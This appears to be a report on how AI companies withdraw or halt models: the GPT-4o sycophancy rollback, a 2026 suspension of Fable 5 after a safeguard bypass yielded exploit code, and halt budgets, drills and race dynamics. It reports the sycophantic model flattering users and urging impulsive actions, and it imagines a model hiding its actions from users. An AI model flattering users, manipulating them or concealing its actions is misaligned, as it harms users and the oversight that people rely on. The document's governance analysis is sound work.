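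A laboratory that withdraws a model immediately loses the revenue from it. The laboratory may also have promised its customers notice. In its developer documentation, Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, which is reasonable for replacing an old model but far too long for withdrawing a dangerous one. Contracts with large customers may also guarantee a level of service, and a laboratory that breaks such a guarantee could owe them compensation unless it has kept a right to suspend the model.

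To withdraw a model, the executives who approved its launch also have to admit that they were wrong, which they don't have to do when they delay a launch.

### The order of a withdrawal

A company that decides to withdraw a model has to do five things, usually in this order:

1. Choose a replacement. It has to handle most of the same work, have enough computing power behind it and be free of the fault. An older model from the same family may not be.
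2. Notify customers. They need to know what is stopping and when, which model will take over, and what to do about unfinished tasks. In an emergency the notice may be an hour or less.
3. Cut access through the company's own products, including the API, the connection that lets other companies' software use the model.
4. Cut access through cloud resellers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell other companies' models to their own customers, so the laboratory may need their help.
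5. End internal use, by stopping the company's own agents and cancelling the credentials they work with.

If the company fears that the model will act on its own, it should end internal use first, because the company's agents can reach systems that customers can't.

A developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public, because downloaded copies run without any connection to the developer. It can change the licence and ask websites to delete their copies, but people who want to misuse the model will ignore both. In March 2023, someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had given only to approved researchers. Meta asked websites to take the copies down, but others kept circulating.

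### Two withdrawals of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model for over a year, and OpenAI withdrew it twice, once because of its behaviour and once to simplify the product.

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company acknowledged that this behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

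Some expert testers had warned before the launch that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the update. By Sunday 27 April, it knew this had been a mistake. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports.

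The rollback shows that a company can undo a recent change within days, even for hundreds of millions of people. But OpenAI's task was unusually easy because it still had the previous version, it controlled ChatGPT, and few people had likely come to depend on an update less than a week old.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. This was a product decision rather than a safety halt. OpenAI wanted users to move to the new model and did not claim that the old one was dangerous. Many users protested, some because they had built their working routines around GPT-4o and others because they had become attached to its personality. The next day, CEO Sam Altman promised to bring it back for paying users, and it returned within a week.

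OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Some of them objected, but most users had had six months to get used to its successors.

The August protests show that a more capable replacement may not satisfy customers. They are weaker evidence that users could defeat a safety halt, since OpenAI had no strong reason to refuse them. A company that had found a danger could explain it, and many users would accept the explanation. But the warmth some users missed in August was probably related to the flattery that worried OpenAI in April. If a model is dangerous because people rely on it too much, the users at greatest risk may also be the most opposed to withdrawing it.

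### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic's customers lost access to its newest model for about 18 days in June 2026. The US government forced the company to withdraw it, so the episode is evidence about how practical it is to withdraw a model, not about Anthropic's willingness to do so.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
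| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells US officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts its controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to Anthropic's own products, with the cloud resellers to follow |

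Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon told Anthropic, but Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials sent him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells its models, so a commercial partner helped bring about this halt, whether or not it meant to.

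Officials already distrusted Anthropic. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust* reports that they had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier version of Mythos, then learned that about 50 more had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly ended its access, and a person close to Anthropic denied that Anthropic had withheld the company's name.

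The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had a chance to act voluntarily. A White House official said the government had spent hours "begging them" to cooperate, while a person familiar with Anthropic's position said the company was given a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* relays both accounts from Politico.

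The order required Anthropic to shut the models down immediately for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it disabled both models for all customers that night, even though the order did not require it to cut off Americans.

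Customers kept access to the other Claude models. New sessions in Anthropic's products opened with the user's default model or Opus 4.8, the company's next best. According to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error, and requests from outside software failed until developers chose another model. Those errors could also do damage. If an agent stops halfway through moving a company's records, for example, someone has to find out which ones it moved.

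A particular danger is also hard to remove by replacing the model. Anthropic found in tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws as Fable 5 and write the same demonstration code. If those tests were right, customers who switched to Opus 4.8 kept the ability that had alarmed the government. The shutdown did protect them from any more serious, undiscovered way around Fable 5's safeguards.

To get the model back on sale, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Within days of the relaunch, some users complained that the model had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

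### What the suspension cost

Anthropic has not published a figure for its lost sales, and Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* argues that nobody can calculate one from its published revenue. For a rough sense of scale, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. Second-quarter revenue was therefore about $11.6 billion, or $2.3 billion for an average 18 days. The suspension probably cost only a fraction of that, because the other models stayed on sale and many subscribers had been getting Fable 5 at no extra charge.

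The damage to investors' confidence also seems to have been limited. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. Anthropic completed its record listing six months before that date. In its prospectus, Anthropic still warned that similar government action could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm" (Reuters, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

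But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, which Weiss Ratings considers too short for customers to become dependent on it. The suspension is good evidence that a laboratory can switch off a new model quickly, but it is little help in predicting what would happen if a laboratory withdrew a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year.

### Making withdrawal practical

A laboratory can reduce that dependence by keeping the previous model running after it launches a new one. Developers could choose a fallback when they first connect to the new model, so their software would switch automatically. Anthropic already does something similar on a small scale by sending requests to Opus 4.8 when its classifier blocks them from Fable 5. If it could send every request there, it could withdraw Fable 5 without most of June's errors. It would need enough computing power for the extra traffic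 but could reuse the chips that had been running Fable 5.

Customer contracts should let the laboratory suspend a model immediately if it reasonably believes the model is dangerous. Many contracts excuse a supplier that has to obey a government order, which would have helped Anthropic in June. But that excuse may not cover a company that withdraws a model by choice, so the contract needs a separate clause for voluntary withdrawal. Customers would accept this clause more readily if it guaranteed a replacement and a refund for any service they didn't receive. Agreements with cloud resellers need the same clause and should require removal within hours, or resellers could keep selling the model after the laboratory had removed it from its own products.

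Releasing a model in stages also helps. If a company starts with a few thousand customers and adds more each week, a danger that appears in the first month affects fewer people. The company can also withdraw a model in stages, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it changed the system prompt before replacing the model. For a hacking risk, a company might block the dangerous function within an hour, then stop accepting new customers, and shut the model down only if the block failed. Withdrawing in stages would be too slow if the model were already attacking other systems.

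A laboratory that knows more about its customers can also withdraw a model from only some of them. In June, Anthropic had to cut off American hospitals along with everyone else because it couldn't tell who was a foreign national. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need a way to check AI users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Collecting that information reduces privacy, so a laboratory might ask for it only from customers who want the most dangerous functions.

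### Has a laboratory done this by choice?

No frontier AI company is publicly known to have voluntarily withdrawn its leading model because of a danger and left customers with a weaker one. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 comes closest, because it was voluntary and partly for safety, but it removed a bad update and returned customers to the version they had used the week before.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). He believed the government had misunderstood a minor flaw, so his resistance doesn't show that he would keep selling a model he thought was dangerous. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including the much less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code. But Anthropic ran those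 tests itself, and a White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had seen enough evidence of a serious vulnerability.

His refusal does suggest that companies demand more proof of danger after a launch than before it. OpenAI restricted work on the unreleased Astra because it could not rule out a danger. Anthropic was already selling Fable 5 when it argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic may have been right, but this argument gets stronger as a model gains users, even if the danger stays the same.

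A board could limit this effect by deciding before each launch what would make it withdraw the model. Anthropic's proposed method for scoring jailbreaks would help. The score depends on how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" immediately, but doesn't promise to withdraw the model.

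## Budgeting for a halt and rehearsing it

Once a board has decided what would make it withdraw a model, it needs to know whether the company could afford to do so. Sharma suggests asking the chief financial officer for a financial projection of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. The projection should show which computing bills would continue, what the company would owe its customers, and what would happen to its cash, its financial forecasts and its employees' pay. The 90 days is only an assumption for a stress test, and a real halt could be much shorter or longer.

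Outsiders can make a rough version of this calculation for Anthropic, because it had to publish its accounts before it listed.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic orders computing power years before it knows how much it will sell. If it orders too little, customers go to rivals, and if it orders too much, it may not earn enough to pay for it. In *Future in motion*, Muppidi and Huang quote Amodei calling the range of possible needs a "cone of uncertainty". He has said that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the bottom tenth of its growth forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected. Its board should ask whether that plan also leaves enough money to get through a halt.

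Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The part that matters for a 90-day halt is the $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, or about $17.4 billion per 90 days.

The bill then rises. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion in costs by the end of 2030, so from October 2027 it will owe about $29 billion per 90 days on average. A halt that it could easily afford in 2027 may be much harder to afford in 2029.

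Press reports give smaller totals, mainly because they count different contracts. An early draft of the prospectus showed about $450 billion of cloud agreements over seven to ten years, most of them non-cancellable, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Spread evenly, that is $11 billion to $16 billion per 90 days. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026) puts the total above $600 billion by adding more than $160 billion for chips leased through Broadcom, a chip company.

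Reuters had reported $518 billion from an earlier confidential draft. About 80% of that could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) added up the deals named in the first public filing and got $782 billion to $807 billion, but that sum mixes minimum payments with maximums and estimates.

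Of the $895.4 billion in commitments that Anthropic reported on 2 November, $213.8 billion came from agreements that could still be terminated or that depended on conditions such as a supplier finding finance, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). But these agreements accounted for only $4.3 billion of the payments due in the next 12 months, so Anthropic could save very little from them during a halt in that period.

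The contract with SpaceX is easier to leave. Tom's Hardware reports that it will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery and that, from early 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. The notice period is as long as the halt in this example, so Anthropic would save nothing until the halt was over, and it would restart with less computing power.

### Three 90-day cases

The calculation below starts on 30 September 2026 and assumes that Anthropic borrows nothing, cancels no contracts and dismisses no staff.

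Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, slightly more than the $16.8 billion in early reports. It had an operating loss of $567 million, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), so its operating costs were about $17.5 billion. Computing probably accounted for $10.6 billion of that, which is the second quarter's $5.6 billion plus another $5 billion. That leaves about $7 billion for everything else. With the $17.4 billion in computing commitments, Anthropic would spend $24.4 billion in 90 days.

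Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June. Anthropic (2026) announced that it then received $91.6 billion from its listing, including proceeds from extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, and $26.0 billion from the private placement. The total is $249.3 billion before fees.

| Case | Revenue in 90 days | Cash used in 90 days | How long the June cash would last | How long it would last with the listing proceeds |
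|---|---|---|---|---|
| One new model delayed, with existing sales flat | $17.0 billion | $7.4 billion | 2.3 years | 3.9 years |
| A quarter of revenue lost | $12.7 billion | $11.7 billion | 1.9 years | Just over 3 years |
| All models withdrawn | Nothing | $24.4 billion | 15 months | 2 years |

The last two columns assume that the halt lasts until the money runs out and that, after the first year, the computing bill rises to $29 billion per 90 days.

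Most of the $7.4 billion in the first case comes from computing that Anthropic ordered because it expected to grow. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If the delayed model would have brought a similar rise, the delay itself would cost about $5.4 billion.

The second case resembles losing Anthropic's five largest customers, who provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many of the company's customers can cut their spending at any time, so these five could leave quickly. Khaleej Times reports that Meta, one of the largest customers, has already been looking to reduce its use of Claude.

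If Anthropic withdrew every model, most of its income would probably stop at once. Payments based on use grew by $24.2 billion in those nine months and subscriptions by $6.5 billion, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). The estimate leaves out refunds, compensation and customers who never return. But it overstates some costs, because Anthropic pays staff partly in shares and its commissions to resellers would fall with sales.

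Even with those uncertainties, withdrawing every model for 90 days would use only about a tenth of Anthropic's money. Its executives could argue that a halt would hurt growth, but not that it would put the company out of business.

A pause in training might increase revenue at first. Anthropic runs all its work on a shared pool of computing power, and customers want more than the company can supply. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. During a pause, Anthropic could sell some of that capacity to customers of its existing models.

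Anthropic needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending commitments, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Its executives may therefore resist a halt that the company can easily afford, because they fear falling behind on growth they have already spent money to support.

Some of Anthropic's financing also becomes more expensive if growth falls short. Under a March 2026 deal, it can cover some lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% and the notes may convert at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). If it had issued all $42 billion, the higher rate would cost an extra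 $410 million over 90 days. Converting all of it at the discount would give Broadcom shares worth about $49 billion. Anthropic should try to renegotiate the conditions so that revenue lost to a safety halt doesn't count against it.

### What outsiders can calculate for OpenAI

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. The available revenue figures are unaudited and come from unnamed sources. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports, citing one such source, that OpenAI told investors in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI declined to comment.

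If those figures are right, OpenAI would take in $12 billion to $17 billion in 90 days. Losing a quarter of that revenue would cost it $3 billion to $4 billion, and withdrawing all its models would cost it the full amount. It has promised to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, and in February 2026 it expanded its $38 billion contract with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years. But outsiders don't know how much falls due each quarter or how much cash OpenAI holds, so they can't say how long it could sustain a halt. OpenAI's directors can get these figures now and should not wait for a prospectus.

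### Who can use the power, and has anyone tried it?

Sharma tells boards to check that they have money, the authority to pause, and consequences for anyone who bypasses the rules.

A company should specify who can order a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before a restart, and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause should have to record their name and reasons before the release. If management bypasses a safeguard, the company should promptly report it to the responsible board committee, which should require a plan to correct the problem. The board should also set the penalties in advance, because otherwise it will struggle to punish an executive whose unauthorised launch happened to go well.

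Rosenbacke and colleagues set a standard for judging what a company says about these powers. Its answer must contain four things:

- the name of a person who owns the decision, since a committee or job title is not enough
- the date when the arrangement took effect or will do so
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that the company has used or has tested under independent observation

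A company that has neither budgeted for a halt nor rehearsed one should say so. Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather a company write "we have not yet stopped anything" than describe a process. They also warn against treating the number of stops as a score, because a good challenge can change a decision before a stop is needed.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic fully meets this standard. OpenAI's Control Room has a launch date and a measurable stopping time but no published independent test. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy identifies its two final decision-makers by job title instead of by name. The company has carried out a stop by delaying pretraining for six weeks, but it has not shown that anyone independent observed the delay.

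### Lessons from rockets, factories and stock exchanges

Before a rocket launch, a controller asks each team in turn whether it is ready. Any team can hold the rocket by answering "no-go", without having to persuade anyone. An AI company could poll its testing, security and monitoring teams in the same way, and launch a system only if every team said it was ready. At OpenAI, by contrast, people who want a halt normally have to persuade the chief executive.

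A poll can still fail if managers answer on behalf of their engineers. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching because cold weather might stop the rubber seals from working. After NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers met privately and reversed it over the engineers' objections. The senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the dispute. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

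Thiokol's engineers could not prove that the seals would fail. AI testers will often be in the same position, because their evidence may show only that they can't rule out a danger. An AI company should therefore include the people who ran the tests in its poll, and record any change to their advice and who made it.

At Toyota, any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line, and nobody may punish them for it. Workers can use the cord routinely because a short stop costs little. A 90-day halt is too expensive to practise, but an AI company can let any engineer pause a single training run for an hour. These pauses would get staff used to stopping work and executives used to allowing it.

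Stock exchanges decide in advance what will halt trading, so nobody has to make that decision during a panic. For most of the trading day in the United States, for example, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index stops trading for 15 minutes. An AI company can copy the automatic trigger, but it should not copy the automatic restart, because waiting may calm investors but does not make a dangerous model any safer.

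### A drill for the board

A board could rehearse a halt once a year, and again before any launch that the company's revenue forecast depends on. The chair of the safety committee would plan the drill with an outside evaluator and tell only the people needed to run it safely.

The drill begins ten days before a planned launch. A tester reports through the usual channels that the new model sometimes hides its actions from users, a result invented for the drill. The organisers then watch who passes the report on and whether anyone softens it. Once the report reaches the committee, or fails to arrive in time, they reveal that it is a drill and ask everyone to carry on as if the result were real.

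The chief financial officer presents the 90-day budget, and the chief executive makes the best case for launching. The directors then vote as if one seat were empty. If they order a halt, staff carry it out on something real but unimportant, such as a small training run and a little-used model that a cloud reseller also sells, while an independent observer times them. Finally, an executive tries to restart the run without the committee's approval.

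The pass marks below are a starting point, and a company should tighten them if its agents can do serious damage within minutes.

| Part of the drill | Pass mark | Sign that the power exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The committee gets the original test results within 24 hours | It gets a summary from the team planning the launch |
| Poll | Every team, including the testers, answers in writing before seeing the other answers | Managers answer for their engineers |
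| Vote | The board can issue a valid order that day despite the empty seat and the chief executive's opposition | Its lawyers can't agree on who may give the order |
| Money | The budget covers computing bills, customer contracts and loan conditions | The only forecast assumes that the launch goes ahead |
| Stop | The training run ends within 30 minutes of the order, and the reseller removes the model within a day | Staff wait for the chief executive's permission |
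| Restart | The system refuses to run the job | The executive who opposed the halt can end it alone |

The company should have to pass every part of the rehearsal, because one failure can undo a halt. If it fails a part, it should repeat that part within a month or so, while people still remember what went wrong.

A drill tests a company's procedures better than its resolve, because directors know that no real revenue is at risk. A record of delaying real launches and missing forecasts as a result is better evidence of resolve.

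A board that holds a drill and fixes the faults it finds has good evidence that it took its oversight duty seriously. Some lawyers may still advise against a drill, because shareholders could use a bad result in court. That risk is real if the directors learn that nobody can stop a model and then do nothing.

The company could publish the date of the drill, the name of the person who gave the order, the stopping times and the observer's report. That would meet all four of Rosenbacke and colleagues' requirements without revealing anything about the model. At Anthropic, investors could also compare this record with Amodei's pledge not to bend to business pressure.

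The board should also check whether executives' bonuses depend on launching a model by a certain date. If they do, executives will lose money by obeying an order to halt. The board can remove that conflict by agreeing in advance that a safety halt moves the date.

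## Holding a halt while rivals continue

Anthropic has enough money to survive a 90-day halt, but its rivals would keep working. Executives who oppose a halt can therefore argue that stopping alone does more harm than good, because the company falls behind and less careful companies build the same dangerous system a few months later.

Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies "would set the pace" and careful ones could no longer do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who are much more critical of the industry, agree that a company pausing alone could lose years of work and leave the world no safer.

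### What a lone halt does to the total risk

Suppose four companies are building frontier models, and each has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that all four avoid one is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 92.2%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 7.8%. If one company halts, that falls to 5.9%. But if the other three then hurry, and the risk from each rises to about 2.7%, the total returns to about 7.8%.

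These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument assumes both that the halt makes rivals more dangerous and that the company that stops was no more dangerous than the rest. The second assumption is often wrong, because a board usually considers a halt after finding a problem with its own model.

| Risk from the company that may halt | Total risk if it carries on | Total if it halts and each rival stays at 2% | Risk per rival that would cancel the gain |
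|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (unusually careful) | 6.4% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| 2% (average) | 7.8% | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| 10% (has found a serious fault) | 15.3% | 5.9% | 5.4% |

The argument against stopping alone is therefore strongest for a careful company with no particular problem. A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's systems is closer to the bottom row, where its rivals would have to become more than twice as dangerous to cancel the benefit of stopping.

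Nobody knows whether rivals would speed up if one company halted. They would gain customers and perhaps staff, which would help them train the next model sooner. But companies also hurry because a competitor is close, so losing one might let them slow down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article. That shows a rival continuing, but Google was probably not reacting to Anthropic's latest delay, because Anthropic did not announce it until 30 November.

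Rivals' beliefs about the danger may matter more than their potential gains. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes how researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute mathematically modeled a two-player race. In one outcome, both players would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting only when it comes to expect more harm to itself from a catastrophe. If the model is right, a company that halts should publish its evidence quickly, because keeping its reasons secret would give rivals a chance to gain ground without giving them a reason to stop.

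The calculation also treats the companies' risks as independent, although they train models in similar ways. In the extreme case, where all four would fail for the same reason or not at all, the total risk is 2% whether or not one of them stops. Discovering the shared fault could still be extremely valuable.

A temporary halt can also reduce risk after it ends. If the company uses the time to halve its own risk to 1% and then resumes development, the total risk is 6.8% instead of 7.8%. If it publishes the method and all four companies halve their risk, the total is 3.9%. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thinks that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce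 the danger.

A halt can also set an example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This probably works better for cheap practices than for a long delay. Regulators may learn more from a halt than from a warning, because the company has given up revenue over the danger and can show them the test results behind its decision.

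The longer a company halts, the more ground it loses. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than six to 12 months. Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about a quarter of a six-month lead over China. Fear of losing the lead to China is therefore a weak reason to refuse a short halt, though a much better reason to refuse a year-long one.

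### How the argument entered company rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic says the old policy applied whether or not other developers did the same.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. It now recommends safeguards for the whole industry but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that reach its threshold for automated research:

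- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk. It will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

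Neither promise covers a close race with one careless rival, when executives will feel the most pressure to continue. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it could still decide not to.

NPR reports that in November 2026 METR found Anthropic's AI capabilities improving at about twice the previous rate, mostly because AI tools were helping its researchers. That is close to Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Anthropic has promised to delay while it is in the lead, but that promise probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI and Google are so close that Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor was about to reach the same point.

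Anthropic's rules somewhat limit its ability to use rivals as an excuse for continuing. If it believes the industry's overall risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing its risk with that of other developers, it must publish the comparison and say what it has done to encourage regulation. As described earlier, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report, but only if the comparison plays "a major role" in the decision. GovAI points out that these reports let Anthropic signal that the industry's risk is unacceptably high even while it proceeds.

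The Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, interprets the policy, and so may decide what counts as "major" and therefore whether the board and the trust get a vote. Anthropic could fix this weakness by requiring their approval whenever a Risk Report relies on rivals' risks at all.

OpenAI has a similar exception in its Preparedness Framework. If a rival develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It also has to:

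- judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk
- announce publicly that it is doing so
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back up that claim.

The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but a company can be safer than its most reckless competitor and still be dangerous. The exception does not require the board's approval, so OpenAI's management could use it to shorten a halt unless the directors stepped in.

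In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping this promise would remove one competitor from the race while still using its researchers' knowledge. The merger with Anthropic that OpenAI's directors discussed in November 2023 would have had a similar effect. But under the charter, OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, and few executives would say that of a company taking their customers.

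Critics of Anthropic's change object as much to the broken promise as to the new rule. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that almost every Anthropic employee they had asked about the old policy called it an explicit commitment and told them to hold the company to it. Joint restraint depends on rivals trusting each other's promises, and they have less reason to do so if a company can withdraw one once it becomes hard to keep.

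Amodei rejects a full pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they couldn't. Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why it would notice in time if it couldn't. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included China, which would show whether Amodei objects to any pause or only to pausing while China continues.

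### The call to slow down together

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He proposed that independent evaluators work permanently inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He did not propose a general halt to training. Of the three proposals, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

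Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Hassabis supported the direction but said the details needed work. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

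The governments were less receptive. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. The United States has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could at least help each side learn of dangers the other has found.

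According to thezvi, Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that it would bring in evaluators but that the rest of the pacing plan had to apply across the industry. He also reads Anthropic as claiming in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless AI helps build its own successors. Investors could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

About a month later, on 30 November, Amodei announced the six-week pretraining delay, which moved the start from November to January. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security and alignment work by then. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Anthropic must wait 14 days before using newly trained models that advance the frontier to help with research on their successors, except for safety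 work.

Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic will observe alone. The difference gives a rough idea of how far Anthropic's own commitments fall short of what it wants everyone to do. NPR reports that Altman called the competition a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and "a bad thing".

### Who could check or enforce a joint halt

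If companies agreed to stop together, each would want proof that the others had stopped. The New Indian Express notes that arms-control treaties could limit missiles because satellites could count them, but a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's claim that these evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

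Rosenbacke and colleagues write that independent evaluators can look and warn, but companies still decide. Evaluators also lack the full access that the companies promised, and their independence is open to question. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, a fee large enough to discourage it from reporting bad news. A fund that every frontier company paid into and none controlled could pay evaluators instead.

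Rosenbacke and colleagues point to banking, where supervision began as an agreement among the banks before the law made it binding. AI companies could take a similar first step by signing a contract that lets an evaluator keep a training run paused until it confirms that the company has met its restart conditions.

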